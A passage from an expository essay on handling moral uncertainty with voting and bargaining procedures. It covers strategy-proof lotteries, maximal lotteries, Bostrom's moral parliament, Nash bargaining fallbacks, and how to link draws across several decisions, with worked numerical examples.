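The difficulty appears when three delegates rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so there is no Condorcet winner. But the first delegate can make B the Condorcet winner by moving it above A, and each of the others can secure her own second choice in the same way. If second choices are worth 0.9, a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can remove this incentive only by making an honest vote worth at least 0.9 to each delegate, or 2.7 in total. The total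 is only 1.9 whichever option wins, because the winner is worth 1 to one delegate, 0.9 to another and nothing to the third.

If second choices are worth less than 0.5, delegates face the opposite temptation. A delegate whose second choice is about to win can sometimes gain by creating a cycle, which gives her favourite a chance. With three options and a rule that gives each a one-third chance whenever there is a cycle, only a value of exactly 0.5 removes both temptations. Few theories will rate their second choice exactly halfway between the best and worst options, and a theory that only ranks options does not specify how far apart they are.

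### Counting fewer lies as manipulation

In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) let delegates hold any values but disregard some of their lies. Gibbard counts a lie as manipulation if it would raise the delegate's expected utility on at least one scale that fits her ranking. Under weak strategy-proofness, a lie counts only if it would raise her expected utility on every such scale.

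This weaker standard suits theories that only rank options. On MacAskill's reading, Kant's ethics gives no way to compare its second-ranked option for certain with a gamble between its first and third, so a Kantian delegate has no reason to lie to exchange one for the other. A utilitarian delegate knows how much better one option is than another, so she may gain from a lie that the standard does not rule out.

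Brandt and Lederer describe a large family of rules that meet this requirement. Each option gets a score, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. If a delegate swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot, only their scores may change. The score of the option she raises must not fall, and if it stays the same, so must the other score. A delegate therefore cannot raise her favourite's score or lower her last choice's score by lying. If her lie increases the total, her favourite's share falls. If it reduces the total, her last choice's share rises. If the total stays the same, the score of the option she ranks highest, among those whose scores change, must fall. In each case, she is worse off on some scale.

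One such rule squares the total credence behind each option. In the 40/35/25 example, the scores are 1,600, 1,225 and 625, which gives A a 46 percent chance, B 36 percent and C 18 percent. Taking the tenth power instead raises A's chance to 79 percent and leaves C with less than 1 percent. Higher powers can bring the rule as close as the person likes to always choosing the option with the most first-choice support. Because the rule squares each option's total rather than each theory's credence, dividing a theory into several versions does not affect the result.

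Some delegates could still gain by lying. T3 ranks the options C, A, B. If its delegates all vote for A under the squaring rule, A's chance rises from 46 to 78 percent and C's falls from 18 percent to zero. The delegates gain from this if they value A at more than about 0.58 on a scale where C is 1 and B is 0.

Other rules in the family score options by their head-to-head contests and can give a Condorcet winner all the probability. Such a rule would choose the compromise in the example from Dutta and colleagues, where a thousand voters have different favourites but share a second choice, because the shared choice beats every favourite by 999 votes to 1. But Brandt and Lederer found no weakly strategy-proof rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and never gives a dominated option any chance. They suspect that none exists, although some rules come arbitrarily close.

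Ties remove most of these gains. Once voters can rank options equally, no weakly strategy-proof rule always elects the Condorcet winner. A weakly strategy-proof rule that must draw at even odds from a shortlist and exclude dominated options can draw only from the favourites of one or two fixed voters. Weak strategy-proofness therefore suits theories that don't assign numerical values to options, but works poorly for theories that consist of prohibitions, which often rank several permitted acts equally.

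#### How much must a rule leave to chance?

Barberà (1977) proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that a rule that satisfies a unanimity condition and does not leave too much to chance is either dictatorial or "uniformly manipulable". So a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the condition cannot prevent manipulation by using chance only rarely. Brandt lists Barberà's result among the impossibility results that hold even under a very lenient standard, which counts a lie as manipulation only if everything that could win after it is at least as good as everything that could have won before. The power rules avoid the problem because an option with any first-choice support keeps some chance of winning, however small.

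Shortlisting options and choosing among them later does not help. One rule from Karmokar and colleagues shortlists the favourites of two randomly drawn voters. Choosing between these at even odds gives each voter's favourite a fixed chance of winning, exactly as in a random dictatorship. With three options and at least four voters, there are additional rules under which an option's chance of being shortlisted depends on which group of voters ranks it first. These rules also shortlist only options that somebody ranks first, so a compromise that is everyone's second choice is never shortlisted.

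#### Standards that depend on what delegates know

Some standards are so weak that they hardly constrain the choice of rule. Under one of them, a rule fails only if a lie can improve on the best or the worst result that voting honestly could produce. According to *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026), the Borda rule meets this standard when there are at least three voters, although T2's delegate could defeat A under Borda just by moving A to the bottom of her ballot.

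She did need to know roughly how the others would vote. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) examines rules that use only first choices, treat voters alike and elect any option that a majority ranks first. Under these rules, every lie could backfire unless the liar knows at least half of the votes. A secret ballot would therefore make lying riskier for members of an ethics committee, unless they have sat together for years and can predict each other's votes.

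### Settling for an approximation

In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023) keep Gibbard's full requirement of strategy-proofness and study how nearly a rule can satisfy other requirements. With *m* options, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner more than a 2/*m* chance of being chosen. The majority vote on a random pair reaches this limit, because a Condorcet winner wins whenever it is in the pair.

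Tolerating a small chance of a dominated option gains little either. If a strategy-proof rule for *m* options never gives a dominated option a chance above (1 − ε)/*m*, it must amount to using a random dictatorship with a probability of at least ε and some other strategy-proof rule the rest of the time. For example, with four options and a limit of 5 percent, ε is 0.8, so the person would draw a dictator at least 80 percent of the time. She also has to trade off favoring the Condorcet winner against avoiding dominated options. With four options, guaranteeing the Condorcet winner a 30 percent chance gives a dominated option at least a 20 percent chance in some cases. It is hard to see why she should run that risk of doing something that all her theories rank below another available act.

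Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asks how well a strategy-proof lottery can approximate an ordinary voting rule. He divides the average score of the option the lottery selects by the highest score available. For the Borda rule, the results in the 40/35/25 example look encouraging. A lottery with Zeckhauser's extra ballots for higher-ranked options has an average Borda score of 114, which is 81 percent of the highest score, A's 140. The theory lottery achieves 76 percent, and giving each option an equal chance achieves 71 percent.

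Strategy-proof lotteries do much less well in the worst case. When there are many options, none can guarantee much more than half of the highest Borda total, and picking an option at random already guarantees half. Someone who accepts MacAskill's case for the Borda rule therefore cannot expect a strategy-proof lottery to be a close substitute for it. If the aim is instead to select an option with many first-choice votes, the best possible guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, so it halves when the number of options *m* quadruples.

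### Options on a line

Some moral questions concern an amount, such as how much of one's income to give away. Suppose a person has 25 percent credence in a theory whose ideal is to give nothing, 40 percent in one whose ideal is 10 percent of income, and 35 percent in one whose ideal is 50 percent. Each theory prefers amounts closer to its ideal. To find the credence-weighted median, she goes through the ideals from lowest to highest, adding up the credences until the total reaches half. The total is 25 percent at the first ideal and 65 percent at the second, so she gives 10 percent of her income, without any lottery.

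The delegate for the most demanding theory would like her to give more. If the delegate claims an ideal of 100 percent, the cumulative weight still passes half at 10, so the median doesn't change. Claiming 5 percent lowers the median to 5, which is worse for the delegate. A weighted mean would give the delegate much more scope to manipulate the result. It starts at 0.25 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.35 × 50 = 21.5 percent of income, and claiming 100 raises it to 39.

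Lying about distance doesn't change the median because the median doesn't take distance into account. The person would give 10 percent whether the demanding theory's ideal were 11 percent or 100. This stops an extreme theory from dominating her decisions, but it also disregards the theory's argument that a gift of 10 percent leaves people to die. And if slightly more than 15 percentage points of credence moved to the demanding theory, her giving would jump from 10 percent to 50.

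Some moral theories don't fit on the line. Under one theory, a gift too small to pay for an operation might be a waste, so giving nothing would be better than giving 5 percent, but giving 10 percent would be better than either. Another might require 10 percent and treat anything more as optional, so its delegate could name any amount from 10 percent up without going against the theory. If the 40 percent theory were of this kind and its delegate named 50, the median would be 50. The person would need a convention for these cases, such as always taking the lowest acceptable amount.

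Suppose she must also decide how to divide her gift between people and animals, so that the options form an area instead of a line. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a 2002 theorem that applies here. If preferences can curve away from a single ideal point in any manner, requiring strategy-proofness again leaves only random dictatorship.

Even if the options don't lie on a line, electing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof as long as every set of ballots the delegates could submit has one. Suppose a delegate's lie changes the winner from X to Y. X beat Y on the honest ballots and Y beats X on the altered ones, so she must prefer X to Y but have ranked Y above X, and her lie has made the result worse for her. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) credits Campbell and Kelly with proving that for an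 odd number of voters, this is the only strategy-proof rule that is not a dictatorship and allows every option to win. But the person has to reject any ballot that could produce a cycle, even if it is a delegate's sincere ranking.

### Maximal lotteries

If cycles are possible, there may be no Condorcet winner, but the person can still use a maximal lottery. The margin of one option over another is the credence in theories that favour the first minus the credence in theories that favour the second. A lottery is maximal if its average margin over each option is at least zero, and such a lottery always exists. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, explain it as the best strategy in a game where two players each name an option and the player whose option loses pays the other the margin. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all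 the probability.

Jason's three applicants form a cycle. Theories with 30 percent of his credence rank them A, B, C; theories with another 30 percent rank them B, C, A; and theories with the remaining 40 percent rank them C, A, B. So A beats B by 40 points, C beats A by 40, and B beats C by 20. In a three-way cycle, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A a 20 percent chance and B and C 40 percent each. To check the lottery against B, weight each option's margin over B by its chance of being drawn. A beats B by 40 points and is drawn 20 percent of the time, which contributes +8. C loses to B by 20 points and is drawn 40 percent of the time, which contributes −8. The lottery's average margin against B is therefore zero, as it is against A and C.

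Maximal lotteries avoid several faults of the rules described earlier. Adding near-duplicates of one option never changes the chances of the others. In the example of four theories with ties, where repeated draws produced a wasteful lottery, a maximal lottery gives no chance to C or D. In the example of the thousand voters, it is certain to select their shared second choice. The outcome is random only when there is a cycle, and cycles may be uncommon. In simulations with 15 voters, Brandl and colleagues found a Condorcet winner 98 percent of the time with three options and 59 percent with fifty.

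But maximal lotteries use only rankings, so they cannot distinguish a good compromise from a bad one. In Zeckhauser's 101 Club, they select musical comedy, which almost everyone dislikes, because it beats both football and ballet.

Each option's chance also depends on which other options are available. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which adding a third option raises a losing option's chance from zero to one-third. The same happens in Jason's case. If only B and C apply for the job, B is certain to get it, but if A applies too, C has a 40 percent chance. Anyone who wants C to get the job therefore has a reason to encourage A to apply.

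#### How delegates could manipulate them

Someone reasoning alone can use a maximal lottery to settle a cycle without worrying about lies. A committee cannot be so relaxed. Suppose virtue theory has 30 delegates out of a hundred, and some of them falsely report the ranking B, A, C:

| Virtue theory's delegates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report A, B, C honestly | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Half report B, A, C | 29% | 57% | 14% |
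| All report B, A, C | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When half of them lie, the chance of their favourite rises even though fewer of them rank it first, and the chance of their last choice falls by almost two-thirds. The lie benefits them no matter what values they attach to the three applicants, so maximal lotteries fail even Brandt and Lederer's weaker standard. In the theory lottery, the same lie would halve A's chance and leave C's at 40 percent.

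*Strategy-proofness of the randomized Condorcet voting system* (Hoang 2017) proves that no individual voter has an incentive to misreport under this system when the honest ballots produce a Condorcet winner. This holds for voters who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome, but Lederer's result implies that it cannot hold on every utility scale. Hoang also proves that under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, groups of voters can sometimes gain by lying together. This is a serious limitation for moral theories, because a theory with a large share of the credence is equivalent to a group of voters.

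Suppose that one theory with 45 percent of the credence ranks the options A, B, C, another with 45 percent ranks them C, B, A, and a third with 10 percent ranks them B, A, C. The compromise, B, beats A and C by 55 to 45 each and wins for certain. If all the delegates for the first theory instead report A, C, B, then C beats B by 90 to 10. This creates a cycle, and the lottery gives A an 80 percent chance and B and C 10 percent each. On a scale where C is worth 0 and A is worth 1, the lie benefits those delegates unless they value B at 8/9 or more, so it would tempt many who consider B a good compromise.

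The true rankings in this example fit a line with B in the middle, but the false ballot does not, because it puts B last. Hoang proves that maximal lotteries resist manipulation, even by groups, when preferences have a one-dimensional structure. If the committee agrees on the line before voting and accepts only ballots that fit it, the first theory's delegates cannot get a result they prefer to B.

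## Bargaining between theories before the draw

If delegates for different moral theories talked before voting, they could find good compromises that rules based only on rankings can miss. Nick Bostrom proposed such a procedure and developed it with Toby Ord. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does what the parliament decides. He suggests that someone with 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

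Newberry and Ord recommend that this parliament use proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may propose new options, trade votes on one motion for votes on another, or agree to support a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

If nobody negotiates, this gives the same chances as the theory lottery, since it amounts to drawing one ballot from a hat. With negotiation, a ballot may name a compromise instead of the delegate's favourite, so Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator", which suggests that one voter gets her way entirely.

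Zeckhauser's example shows why proportional chances voting rewards compromise. T1 values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while T2 values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. Suppose T1 has 95 of the hundred delegates and T2 has five. Under majority rule, T1's delegates would choose A and offer T2's nothing. Under proportional chances voting, C has a 5 percent chance, and T1's delegates would give something up to remove it. If T2's five delegates switch to B and 20 of T1's do the same, A has a 75 percent chance and B 25 percent. The draw is then worth 0.975 to T1 instead of 0.95, and 0.225 to T2 instead of 0.05.

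The delegates must be able to make binding promises, though. Suppose T1 and T2 have 50 delegates each and all of them promise to vote for B, which would give each theory 0.9. If T2's delegates keep their promise, T1's can get 0.95 by voting for A instead. If both sides break their promise, each theory gets 0.5. Each delegate does best by voting for her favourite, which keeps delegates honest in a theory lottery but also tempts them to break a bargain.

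### Kira's parliament

Newberry and Ord think that Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry. Sixty of the hundred delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, Animal Welfare's ten delegates strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Delegates with strong objections therefore have a reason to bargain with those who care only about how much Kira enjoys her meal.

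It is less clear what they could offer. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so on that theory any draw that gives another dish a chance is better than a guaranteed curry. If dinner is the only thing on the agenda, Human Welfare's 40 delegates have no reason to accept a deal that guarantees the curry. They would do better to make a deal with No Pork's 20 delegates, who do not mind whether Kira has linguine or curry. Those delegates could promise to vote for the linguine if some of Human Welfare's delegates gave up the pork pie.

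The curry is a more plausible outcome if Human Welfare's delegates can get something in return, such as votes on another decision or a new option that combines the curry with a good dessert. Newberry and Ord allow both kinds of deal, but their verdict depends on such deals more than their discussion suggests.

### The pretended lottery

Bostrom originally proposed that the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a draw will follow, but that the person then choose the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord adopt this trick, which avoids ever drawing an option that almost every delegate rejected. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but these delegates are imaginary, so the person can stipulate what they believe.

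The trick can secure a compromise without leaving the outcome to chance. Suppose T1 has 60 delegates and T2 has 40, with the same values as before. T1's delegates expect 0.6 from a draw, so they would accept a guarantee of B, which is worth 0.9 to them. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, they would vote for A and get 1. The compromise therefore depends on deceiving them. An ethics committee could not rely on the deception for long, because its members would compare the votes with the outcomes.

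Newberry and Ord say that the pretended lottery still protects minorities from the majority, but it does so only when the delegates have something to negotiate about. If A and C are the only options, T1's 60 delegates vote for A and win every time, whereas a real draw would give C a 40 percent chance.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises further problems. In one example, a person must choose between two options. One theory considers the first option vastly worse than the second, while a slightly more probable theory considers it a tiny bit better. The delegates have nothing to trade, so the more probable theory wins. One participant suggested adding dummy bills that would never take effect, so that the delegates would believe they had something to trade. He admitted that this was ugly, and it would also require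 a second deception.

The pretended lottery can also split the vote. Suppose eight theories with 11 percent credence each favour eight different options. According to each of these theories, the differences between the eight options are minor, but another option, X, is terrible. A ninth theory, with 12 percent credence, favours X. The delegates of the eight theories believe that X has a 12 percent chance however they divide their own votes, so they see little reason to agree on one option. X then wins with 12 votes, although the person is 88 percent confident that it is terrible. In a real draw, X would have had only a 12 percent chance of winning.

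Something similar could happen to Kira. If No Pork's delegates all vote for the curry and nobody makes a deal, the pork pie wins with 40 votes, and the other dishes get 30 each.

One reply in the discussion was to hold only yes-or-no votes, or to use approval voting. Another was to eliminate options one round at a time, with delegates who forget each round before the next begins. These changes might prevent vote splitting, but each one makes it harder to specify the delegates' beliefs and the bargain they would reach.

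### The Nash bargaining solution

"Negotiation" does not by itself determine an outcome. The usual way to make it precise is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a fallback, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. For each possible agreement, including lotteries, one calculates how much each bargainer gains over the fallback and multiplies the gains together. The solution is the agreement with the highest product. For two theories, this means maximising

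(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the agreement to the two theories and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the fallback. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the solution unchanged, so the method does not require a common unit.

As Kaczmarek and colleagues explain, Nash proved in 1950 that this is the only solution that satisfies four conditions. First, rescaling a bargainer's values does not change the result. Second, no other feasible agreement is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Third, bargainers in identical positions do equally well. Fourth, removing an agreement that the bargainers would not have chosen does not change the result.

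Suppose two equally credible theories value four options as follows:

| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the delegates cannot agree, the person draws a theory at random and chooses A or B accordingly, so each theory gets 0.5 on average. The Nash solution is an even lottery between C and D, which gives each theory 0.75 on average. Each theory gains 0.25 over the random draw, so the product of their gains is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Choosing C or D for certain gives a product of only 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

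T1's delegate can improve on this by claiming that D is worth 0.4 to her instead of 0.6. If *w* is the probability of C, the product is now (0.5*w* − 0.1) × (0.4 − 0.3*w*), which is highest when *w* is about 0.77. T1's true value rises from 0.75 to 0.83, and T2's falls to 0.67. The lie does not change T1's ranking of the options, so it would have no effect in a theory lottery.

Alternatively, T1's delegate could understate how much she minds losing the draw. If she claims that B is worth 0.4 to her instead of 0, the fallback appears to be worth 0.7 to T1. The solution then gives C a probability of 0.83 so that she will still accept the bargain, and the true value of the outcome to T1 rises to 0.85.

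These lies are risky when both delegates tell them. If T1's delegate reports 0.4 for D and T2's reports 0.4 for C, the lies cancel out and each theory still gets 0.75. But if both report less than 0.1, no agreement appears better than the draw. The delegates fall back on the draw between A and B, and each theory gets 0.5.

Hylland's theorem implies that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. Negotiation recovers the compromises that the theory lottery misses, but it relies on information that delegates can benefit from misreporting.

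### What happens if the talks fail

The choice of fallback can matter as much as the delegates' reports. If the person will do nothing unless the delegates agree, and doing nothing is worth 0.7 to T1 and 0.3 to T2, the Nash solution in the example is C for certain. T1 then gets 0.9 and T2 gets 0.6, because T1 has less to lose if the talks fail.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that no fact settles which fallback is correct, since the bargaining is only a metaphor. They consider three main candidates:

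- The random dictator point is the outcome of a theory lottery.
- The anti-utopia point gives each theory the lowest value that any available option has for it.
- An external fallback could be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best for non-moral reasons.

One proposal is to choose whichever fallback makes the resulting theory most satisfactory. This may be acceptable for someone reasoning alone, but in a committee every delegate would argue for the fallback that suits her own moral theory.

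Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it, so that more credible theories have more influence. With two options and two theories that disagree about them, using the anti-utopia point as the fallback gives exactly the theory lottery. Bargaining changes the result only when there are more than two options.

The powers also prevent manipulation by splitting theories. In the four-option example, dividing T1 into two identical versions changes nothing when the powers are used. Without them, the split would count T1's gain twice, raising the probability of C to 0.78 and T1's value to 0.83. T1's delegate gained about as much by lying about D.

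Bargaining mostly prevents theories with tiny credence from dominating, but it can fail to do so when the fallback, the outcome if bargaining breaks down, is especially bad according to the more credible theory. Suppose a person has 99 percent credence in one theory and 1 percent in another, and the theories favour different options. On the 99 percent theory, its favourite is 1 unit better than the other option, which is 200 units better than the fallback. On the 1 percent theory, its favourite is also 1 unit better than the other option, but that option is only half a unit better than the fallback. The Nash solution then selects the 1 percent theory's favourite with certainty.

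When the fallback is a random draw, a delegate can also gain by hiding her theory's aversion to risk. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a donor with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. In one version of the case, the global health theory is so averse to risk that it values a 60 percent chance of all the money no more highly than a guaranteed 36 percent. The other theory is neutral about risk, so its delegate can use the prospect of a draw to bargain for a larger share. On Lloyd's figures, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method gives global health about 50 percent of the money, but the global health delegate could get 60 percent by hiding her theory's aversion to risk.

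### Giving each theory its share

Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this problem with a different fallback. They compare moral theories to traders in a marketplace. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and if the representatives make no deal, each spends her share as she likes. Lloyd's donor would give 60 percent to global health and 40 percent to future generations. Neither representative could improve on this without making the other worse off, so neither would gain by exaggerating.

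The paper suggests that many people find such proportional giving attractive, and that maximising expected choiceworthiness supports it only by coincidence. But the representatives sometimes do better by making a contract. In one example, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Without a contract, one representative would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Preventing malaria has some value under both theories, so the representatives agree to give all the money to a malaria charity.

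Contracts bring back the incentive to lie. In the paper's example, spending everything on fertility is worth 10 to total utilitarianism and −10 to anti-natalism, spending everything on contraception is worth the reverse, and spending everything on the malaria charity is worth 3 to both. If the utilitarian representative claims that the malaria charity is worth only 1 to her, the Nash solution moves about 6 percent of the money to fertility. The result is worth about 3.4 to total utilitarianism and 2.2 to anti-natalism.

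When the person cannot divide her options, each representative instead receives a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in that representative's theory. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what the winner will do. For example, suppose ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If neither shaft is blocked, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. One theory gives the animals equal moral status and favours saving the canaries, while the other gives canaries a lower status and favours saving the giraffes. A fair draw would save five giraffes and ten canaries on average, so both representatives prefer to agree beforehand that the winner will block neither shaft.

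No such contract is possible if a person has 10 percent credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others and 90 percent credence that she should not. The draw then gives her a 10 percent chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer a second version, in which the person chooses whatever the representatives' lottery makes most likely.

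This second version removes the risk of pushing the man but makes lying more profitable. In the four-option example, honest delegates reach an even lottery between C and D, so the person may choose either. If T1's delegate understates the value of D even slightly, C becomes the more likely option and is certain to be chosen, which is worth 0.9 to T1. In a real draw, the same lie would hardly have changed the odds.

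### Threats and coalitions

Delegates can also exploit negotiations without saying anything false. Suppose a fifth option, E, is worth 0.8 to T1 and −1 to T2. T1's delegate announces that if the talks fail and she wins the draw, she will choose E instead of A. If T2's delegate believes her, the fallback is now worth 0.4 to T1 and 0 to T2, and the Nash solution is C for certain. The threat raises T1's value from 0.75 to 0.9, and the delegate never has to carry it out.

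Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, raised this kind of problem in the LessWrong discussion. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates do not engage in blackmail, but said he and Ord had not fully specified what this would rule out. One way to exclude such threats is to fix the fallback in advance by assuming that whoever wins the draw picks her theory's true favourite. Without such a rule, the parliament would favour theories that permit threats. A utilitarian delegate might be willing to threaten something terrible to get a better result, while a Kantian delegate might consider the threat itself wrong.

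Deals between some of the delegates can harm the rest. Suppose three delegates have one vote each. The first two each value their own favourite at 1, a compromise at 0.9 and the other delegates' favourites at 0. The third values her own favourite at 1, the other delegates' favourites at 0.8 and the compromise at 0. If all three vote for their favourites, the draw is worth 0.33 to each of the first two and 0.87 to the third. If the first two agree to vote for the compromise instead, the draw is worth 0.6 to each of them and 0.33 to the third.

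The rule in this example is an ordinary random dictatorship, so no delegate could have gained by misreporting her favourite on her own, but two of them gain by doing so together. Proportional chances voting depends on such deals to find compromises, and it cannot allow only those that leave outsiders unharmed.

Drawing lots limits a coalition's power. Under majority rule, 51 of 100 delegates who vote together control every decision, whereas under proportional chances voting they have a 51 percent chance of deciding each one. But a coalition could use one victory to exclude its opponents from all later votes. Participants in the LessWrong discussion considered having delegates promise never to support such a proposal. One of them expected some delegates to refuse if they thought they could exclude their opponents before being excluded themselves.

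### Computing an honest bargain

A person reasoning alone who already knows what every theory values can avoid all of this by entering the true values into the Nash formula and acting on the result. When one participant in the LessWrong discussion predicted that delegates would always exaggerate, another replied that they could simply decree that delegates "wear their true utility functions on their sleeves".

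The reply is sound, but it leaves the draw as only a fallback that gives each theory its due weight. Bargaining then has to be compared with the Borda rule and expected choiceworthiness on its other merits. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, partly because its verdicts depend on how many decisions the person considers at once. They judged it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior in the version published later, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote.

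An honest bargain also requires more information than many theories supply. The Nash formula depends on how each theory compares a compromise with a gamble. A theory that only ranks options does not make that comparison, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they do not know how to adapt the formula to theories that treat risk differently than it assumes.

Even when a theory supplies values, the person may have to estimate them. In the four-option example, changing one number from 0.6 to 0.4 moved 27 percentage points of probability from D to C. Few people could say with confidence which number better represents a moral theory, and someone who wants C can easily persuade herself that it is 0.4.

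## One draw or many: linking the outcomes of several decisions

Delegates who bargain can trade a vote on one decision for a vote on another. A person who draws lots can link her decisions without negotiation by choosing how the draws depend on one another. Suppose she faces two decisions and divides her credence equally between two theories, T1 and T2, which disagree about both. She could toss a separate coin for each decision, toss one coin and follow the winning theory in both, or toss one coin and follow the winning theory in the first decision and the other theory in the second.

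| | Separate draws | One draw for both | Opposite draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of decisions each theory wins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a given theory wins both | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance that a given theory wins at least one | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each theory has an even chance of winning each decision under all three designs. If only the average number of wins matters, the designs are equally good.

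Using one draw for both decisions suits projects that need two steps. Suppose T1 recommends training as a nurse and then working in a refugee camp, and neither step does much good without the other. The project has a 1/2 chance of success with one draw, a 1/4 chance with separate draws, and no chance if the draws are linked so that T1 wins exactly one of them.

Opposite draws work well when following each theory once is enough to satisfy it. Suppose the person has two free weekends. T1 requires her to visit her sick father on at least one of them, and T2 requires her to volunteer at a shelter on at least one. Opposite draws are certain to satisfy both theories, whereas a single draw for both weekends always leaves one theory unsatisfied.

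In Kant's ethics, a single lie breaches the duty not to lie, so a Kantian delegate needs to win every decision in which lying is an option. But the duty to help others leaves some freedom about when to help, so winning a few of the relevant decisions may be enough.

No design suits both theories if T1 needs to win both decisions to achieve its aim and T2 needs to win at least one. T2 then succeeds exactly when T1 fails, so their chances of success add up to 1 however the person links the draws. She cannot choose a design from her credences alone, because they determine the odds in each decision but not how the draws are linked.

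The choice of design makes less difference for a theory with little credence. If T1 has 90 percent of the credence and T2 has 10 percent, T2's chance of winning at least one of the two decisions is 10 percent with a single draw and 19 percent with separate draws. No design can raise that chance above 20 percent.

### Which links keep delegates honest

All three designs are generalized random dictatorships, rules that draw a sequence of dictators, one for each decision, from a fixed distribution. With two theories and two decisions, there are four possible sequences. Separate draws give each a 1/4 chance. One draw for both decisions gives a 1/2 chance to each of the two sequences in which the same theory appears twice, and opposite draws give a 1/2 chance to each of the other two.

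In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Random Social Choice Functions over Product Domains*, Chatterji, Roy and Sen (2012) studied delegates with lexicographically separable preferences. Such a delegate's ranking of the options in one decision never depends on the outcome of another. She also ranks the decisions by importance, and no gain in a less important decision makes up for a loss in a more important one. If each decision has at least three options, the only unanimous and strategy-proof rules for these delegates are the generalized random dictatorships.

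The result extends Gibbard's theorem on single decisions. Under any of these rules, each decision taken by itself is a random dictatorship with fixed odds. The person can therefore link the draws however she likes, but she cannot let the odds in one decision depend on what the delegates report about another. The odds can differ between decisions if she sets them in advance, so she could give T1 a 70 percent chance in the first decision and a 30 percent chance in the second.

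Yes-or-no decisions allow more freedom. A majority vote on each of them separately is also strategy-proof for these delegates.

Honesty depends on a condition that Chatterji and Zeng (2017) identify in *Random Mechanism Design on Multidimensional Domains* and call top-separability. It does not depend on the strong assumption that the decisions have a strict order of importance. Suppose a theory's favourite combination is a vegetarian diet and a donation to a malaria charity. The theory is top-separable if switching to a vegetarian diet is an improvement whatever the person donates to, and switching to the malaria charity is an improvement whatever she eats. Its ranking of the other diets may still depend on the donation.

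Chatterji and Zeng prove that if every combination could be some delegate's favourite, all generalized random dictatorships are strategy-proof exactly when every delegate's preferences are top-separable. Top-separability is sufficient because, under any fixed sequence of dictators, a delegate's ballot affects only the decisions that the sequence assigns to her. If she has lied about any of these, correcting the lies one at a time replaces each option with the one from her favourite combination, and she prefers the outcome after each correction. Lying therefore cannot help her under any sequence, so it cannot help her when the sequence is drawn at random.

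### Decisions that depend on each other

Suppose a person must choose a language to learn, French or Portuguese, and then a country to volunteer in, Senegal or Mozambique. French is useful in Senegal and Portuguese in Mozambique. Two moral theories, T1 and T2, are equally credible. T1 values French with Senegal at 1, Portuguese with Mozambique at 0.8, and either mismatch at 0. T2 ranks Portuguese with Mozambique first, and its delegate is honest.

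| | T1's expected value if its delegate is honest | If its delegate claims to agree with T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| One draw for both | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Opposite draws | 0 | 0.8 |

With separate draws and honest delegates, the person has a 1/4 chance of ending up with French and Senegal, a 1/4 chance of Portuguese and Mozambique, and a 1/2 chance of a mismatch. T1's expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.45. If T1's delegate names Portuguese and Mozambique instead, everyone appears to agree and T1 gets 0.8 for certain.

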